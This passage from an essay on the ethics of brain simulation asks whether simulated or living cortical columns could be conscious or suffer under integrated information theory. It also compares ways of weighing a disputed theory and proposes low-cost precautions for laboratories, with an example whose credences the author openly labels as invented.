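Neither measure works well as a guide to what matters morally. Someone who only counted subjects could, by that standard, improve the plan with 100 columns by adding strong two-way links until the columns merged. That would cut the number of subjects by 99%, but it would probably also create far more experience. If a column instead broke up into thousands of two-neuron complexes, counting subjects would give it more moral weight than all the people in a small town.

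A different problem with Φ is that it could be very high in a person looking calmly at an empty sky, because the sense of space is a large part of any visual experience. According to IIT, a pain would be one part of a larger cause-effect structure, so the size of that part might seem a better measure of how bad the experience is than the Φ of the whole structure. But nobody has shown that either quantity measures moral weight.

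Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant* points out that equal consideration for every individual works well enough among humans, who are built much alike, but that it is less clear how to extend it to animals. Extending it to fragments of cortex is harder still. Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, argues that it is a mistake to match degrees of consciousness to moral status and research protections at all. If she is right, a laboratory couldn't work out how to treat its columns from their Φ values, even if those values were reliable.

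What the experience is like probably matters more than either number.

### Could a piece of cortex suffer?

Albantakis and colleagues list affect (mood or feeling) among the properties that an experience can lack. So a conscious fragment need not feel good or bad. That is mildly reassuring, but a particular fragment's experience may still have affect.

A better reason for optimism about small pieces comes from a sketch of pain by Tononi and Boly. They think it is too early for a proper account, but guess that a pain in a fingertip is a compound of several things:

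- a burning quality, from tightly linked neurons in an area of cortex that handles touch
- a location, from the grid of connections in that area
- a sense of lasting, from a grid whose connections run in one direction
- relevance to oneself, from a network that supports a concept of the self
- badness, from another network of concepts
- an urge to get away, from a concept of action

A column from touch cortex could supply the burning quality and perhaps some sense of place, but it would lack most of the other ingredients of pain. If the guess is right, the column might have an experience that resembled one ingredient of pain, without suffering. People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, can recognise a pain without minding it, which gives some support to the idea that the ingredients can occur separately.

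Visual cortex seems less worrying still. Under IIT, a silent grid of visual cortex should experience an empty expanse, which Tononi and Boly compare to a state that long-term meditators describe as vivid and often luminous, with no thoughts or sense of self. They also speculate that organoids engineered like the rear of the cortex could become highly conscious, mostly in a spatial way. Such tissue might therefore experience a lot but suffer very little. All of this depends on IIT's account of how experiences get their character, which is less well tested than its account of sleep and anaesthesia.

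This reassurance weakens as the piece gets larger. A sheet that included touch cortex, along with the insula and cingulate cortex, which both seem to help make pain unpleasant, would have many more of the ingredients for pain. An isolated hemisphere may have nearly all of them. Tononi and Boly raise the same issue about patients in whom only a few "brain islands" survive. They ask whether such a patient would just hear sounds or just feel pain, depending on which island was spared. They also ask how big an island would have to be to feel anything, but give no threshold.

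Their dismissal of the smallest complexes doesn't help with a large sheet either. They compare a tiny complex to a temperature of −270°C, which is above absolute zero but isn't warm in any meaningful sense. The comparison is fair for two or three switches, but it would not fit a column whose ten thousand neurons formed a single complex, since the limit on Φ for only 1,024 units already has about 10³⁰⁷ digits. It applies to a column only if the column has split into small complexes.

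### Emulation ethics and starting small

Writers on the ethics of emulation have mostly considered whole animals. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy. As BioEdge describes it, researchers should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. By this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

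The principle is easy to apply to a simulated mouse, but for a simulated column it is unclear what counts as the original. If the original is a column inside a living mouse, IIT implies that it has no experience of its own, and the principle seems to permit any treatment of the simulation. If the original is a slice in a dish, the simulation should be treated like the slice, and physiologists don't generally give slices any protection. The slice is the better match because surroundings matter under IIT. Applying the principle therefore depends on a problem about living slices that nobody has solved.

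"Starting small" can mean emulating whole animals before humans, as Live Science predicts, or simulating a small part of a large animal. The simulation with fewer neurons can be the more worrying one. CyberChild, a simulated infant that the biophysicist Rodney Cotterill designed, had only about 21 neurons per brain region, but it had many regions and a simulated body with needs. Someone who ties feeling to bodily needs should worry more about CyberChild than about a generic sheet of cortex with millions of neurons. Under IIT, whether a simulation felt anything would depend on the hardware and the connections, and the body would matter very little.

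The strongest argument for starting with pieces is that it could prevent mistakes in whole brains. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of people. Emma is nearly incoherent at first. It takes the equivalent of several million years of biological processing to bring her to a state like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million to make her thinking coherent. Bradley and Saad don't offer this as a forecast, but getting a brain model to work does involve a lot of trial and error. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes whole-brain emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical issues.

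Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes a warning from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's *Being No One* that the first machines to meet the minimum conditions for consciousness would have all kinds of deficits, and would experience them. This applies much better to a faulty whole brain than to a faulty column. A column with a badly set potassium current has no sense of self and no plans that the fault could frustrate. If engineers can find that fault in an isolated column, fewer damaged whole minds will have to exist before one works. Some faults will appear only once the regions are connected, so testing columns can't remove the problem entirely.

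Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay systems like Emma until they have resolved the ethical issues. Most of their case doesn't apply to a column. They are concerned with wrongs such as systematic deception, wrongful destruction and inflicting suffering, and a column has no beliefs, so nobody can deceive it. They also argue that now is a good time to think about emulations, because useful ones are not imminent and nobody yet has a motive to discount their interests. That advantage is already gone for columns, because laboratories have been simulating them for years and would find it inconvenient if they mattered morally.

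### How much should a disputed theory count?

Nearly all the concern about columns depends on IIT, which many researchers reject. There are at least three ways to take a disputed theory into account.

**Multiplying by credence** means weighting a possible harm by the probability that the theory implying it is true. Somebody who thinks IIT has a 10% chance of being true would give a harm that exists only under IIT a tenth of its full weight. One advantage is that a failed prediction lowers the concern a little instead of removing it. Another is that the same method can weigh several theories at once and compare the total with the benefits of the research.

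The main objection is that Φ can be large enough to outweigh any doubt about IIT. If harm were proportional to Φ, even a one-in-a-billion credence in IIT would remove only nine digits from a number that might have 10³⁰⁷ digits. IIT would then dominate every decision it was relevant to, however implausible it was. Avoiding this requires a limit on how much a single subject can count, and nothing in IIT determines where that limit should be.

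**Taking precautions once a possibility is realistic** avoids the multiplication. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a realistic possibility that something can feel is enough to justify precautions in proportion to the risk. Bradley and Saad use a similar standard, under which a system merits moral consideration if, given the evidence, there is a non-negligible chance that it has moral interests. They add that taking an undue moral risk can be wrong even when no harm results. Discover describes researchers who would assume that a brain organoid is conscious and then ask whether its experiences could be pleasant or painful.

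This suits the current state of knowledge, in which nobody's credences deserve much trust. People who disagree about theories can still agree on an easy precaution. It is harder to agree on a threshold. Two switches can be conscious under IIT, so a low threshold would include almost everything, while someone who considers IIT unrealistic would include nothing that depends on it. Deciding what counts as "realistic" therefore still requires a judgement about credence. Asking about pain, as the organoid researchers do, makes the rule more manageable, because it directs attention to large pieces with the right regions rather than to pairs of switches.

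Laboratories currently set the theory aside until it has better support, mostly without having decided to. This approach is defensible. An ethics committee can't act on every published theory of consciousness, and rules based on IIT could go out of date with the next version, as any based on its 2004 treatment of one-way chains would have gone out of date.

But direct evidence that overlapping systems have no experience may never come, and a running column has whatever experience it has, if any, while the debate continues. Anyone who waits for that evidence should at least say what other evidence would change their mind. For columns, a sensible choice would be evidence that the system with the highest φs carries a person's experience.

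Precaution seems the most defensible of the three for this problem, provided it is limited to steps that take little money or effort and to large, integrated pieces. The case for precaution would be much weaker if the only option were to stop simulating cortex.

Any of these approaches must also include IIT's rivals. The next table adds global workspace theory, interpreted as applying to any hardware, and the hybrid view, in which φs is calculated on the modelled neurons.

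| What runs | Standard IIT | Global workspace theory | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A column on a conventional computer | No complex matches it | Probably not conscious | Possible subject |
| A whole brain on a conventional computer | No complex matches it | Possibly conscious | Possible subject, probably with a far higher Φ |
| A column on a chip with a circuit for each neuron | Possible subject | Probably not conscious | Possible subject |
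| A whole brain on such a chip | Possible subject, probably with a far higher Φ | Possibly conscious | Possible subject, probably with a far higher Φ |

A column on a conventional computer is the least worrying option. The most worrying is a whole brain on a neuromorphic chip, which all three views allow to be conscious. So someone who can't choose between the theories has a good reason to start with columns on conventional computers. But someone who leans towards the hybrid, counts every subject equally and expects to run a great many columns might prefer to simulate a single whole brain.

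### An example with invented numbers

To estimate how likely it is that an isolated slice is a new subject of more than trivial size, a person needs a credence in IIT apart from the exclusion postulate, a credence in exclusion if the rest of IIT is true, and a probability that the slice forms a sizeable complex if both are true. Every number below is invented, and another person's could easily differ tenfold.

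| | Conventional computer | Chip with a circuit for each neuron | Living slice in a wake-like state |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT, apart from exclusion | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Exclusion, given IIT | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A sizeable complex, given both | 0.1% | 20% | 40% |
| Product | 0.007% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The products are roughly 1 in 14,000, 1 in 70 and 1 in 36.

The last factor matters most when each factor is varied alone over a range that reasonable people might defend. Raising the credence in IIT from 2% to 30% multiplies the result by 15, and raising the credence in exclusion from 40% to 95% multiplies it by about 2.4. Changing the last factor, the only one a laboratory can influence, from its value for a conventional computer to its value for living tissue multiplies the result by 400. With these numbers, someone certain of IIT and exclusion would be less worried about a conventional computer,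 at 0.1%, than someone who gave IIT a 10% chance would be about the neuromorphic chip.

Exclusion has a small effect on the product, and it is included only because the example asks about a *new* subject. An integrated slice would have an experience with or without exclusion, so exclusion can be left out if the question is whether the slice has any experience at all. With the same probabilities of integration, the results would then be 0.01%, 2% and 4%.

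But the figure for the conventional computer is misleadingly low because it leaves out the hybrid. Suppose the same person gives the hybrid a credence of 1%, separately from IIT, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the modelled neurons would form a sizeable complex under it. That adds 0.4 percentage points, 57 times the original 0.007%. It adds the same amount for the neuromorphic chip, so the chip's result is about four times the computer's instead of 200 times. Anyone who relies on IIT's conclusion about computers should therefore spend less time on the details of memory cells and more on whether the theory should be applied to the hardware at all.

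A search for good parameters might take 10,000 runs of the column. If each run has a 0.007% chance of creating a subject, the expected number of new subjects is 0.7. But the runs use the same kind of hardware and depend on the same theory, so either all of them would create a subject or none would. The laboratory would be taking roughly a 1 in 14,000 chance of creating 10,000 subjects, rather than a 70% chance of creating one.

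### What a laboratory could change

The first precaution to consider is the choice of hardware. Most laboratories already simulate cortex on conventional computers, which are the preferable option under IIT, so they need no change. A laboratory that needs the speed of a neuromorphic chip could choose a design in which many modelled neurons share a core. Neither choice counts as a precaution under ordinary functionalism or the hybrid, so laboratories should take other precautions too.

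A model's size matters less than how its neurons connect. Bradley and Saad mention a supercomputer simulation of a cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, most of the number in a human brain. Even if each neuron had its own circuit, IIT would probably find no large complex, just as in a living cerebellum. A few thousand densely interconnected cortical neurons could be a greater concern. A useful rule would be to include only as many neurons with two-way connections as the scientific question needs. A study of how signals first spread from layer to layer, for example, might not need feedback in every run. Large models that combine touch cortex with the regions that make pain unpleasant deserve more scrutiny than a patch of visual cortex of the same size, especially if experimenters plan to feed in signals like those from an injury.

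Copying a program takes almost no effort, so the number of runs can grow without anyone deciding that it should. A laboratory could set most parameters using a small patch and simulate the full column only in the final runs. Because silent units can still contribute to consciousness under IIT, switching off a neuromorphic chip between experiments would be a precaution, whereas merely stopping the stimulus would not.

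A run's duration is harder to define. The cerebellum simulation ran 600 times more slowly than the activity it modelled, so one second of activity took ten minutes to simulate. IIT ties each experience to the state of a complex at the complex's own time step, however long that step is. If slower hardware stretched every step equally without changing the causal structure, a slow run should contain about as many moments of experience as a fast one. Modelled time would then be a better measure of how much experience a run contains than hours on the machine.

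The programmer has to choose something to replace the missing inputs at the cut edges, and this is the least familiar of the choices. Adding noise there is a poor precaution on its own, even though random inputs lowered φs in the four-unit network. Nobody knows how much noise a whole column would need, and enough to make a difference would probably spoil the experiment. It makes more sense to choose the edge inputs for scientific reasons and save an exact description of them with the results, so that somebody with better methods can estimate the column's integration later.

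The slow-wave state is more practical for experiments that don't depend on wakefulness. A researcher studying how a drug binds in a living slice, or whether a model's synapses have the right strengths, may not need the wake-like activity that makes a large complex more likely. If so, they can skip the steps that Barbero-Castillo and colleagues used to make their slices and model more wake-like.
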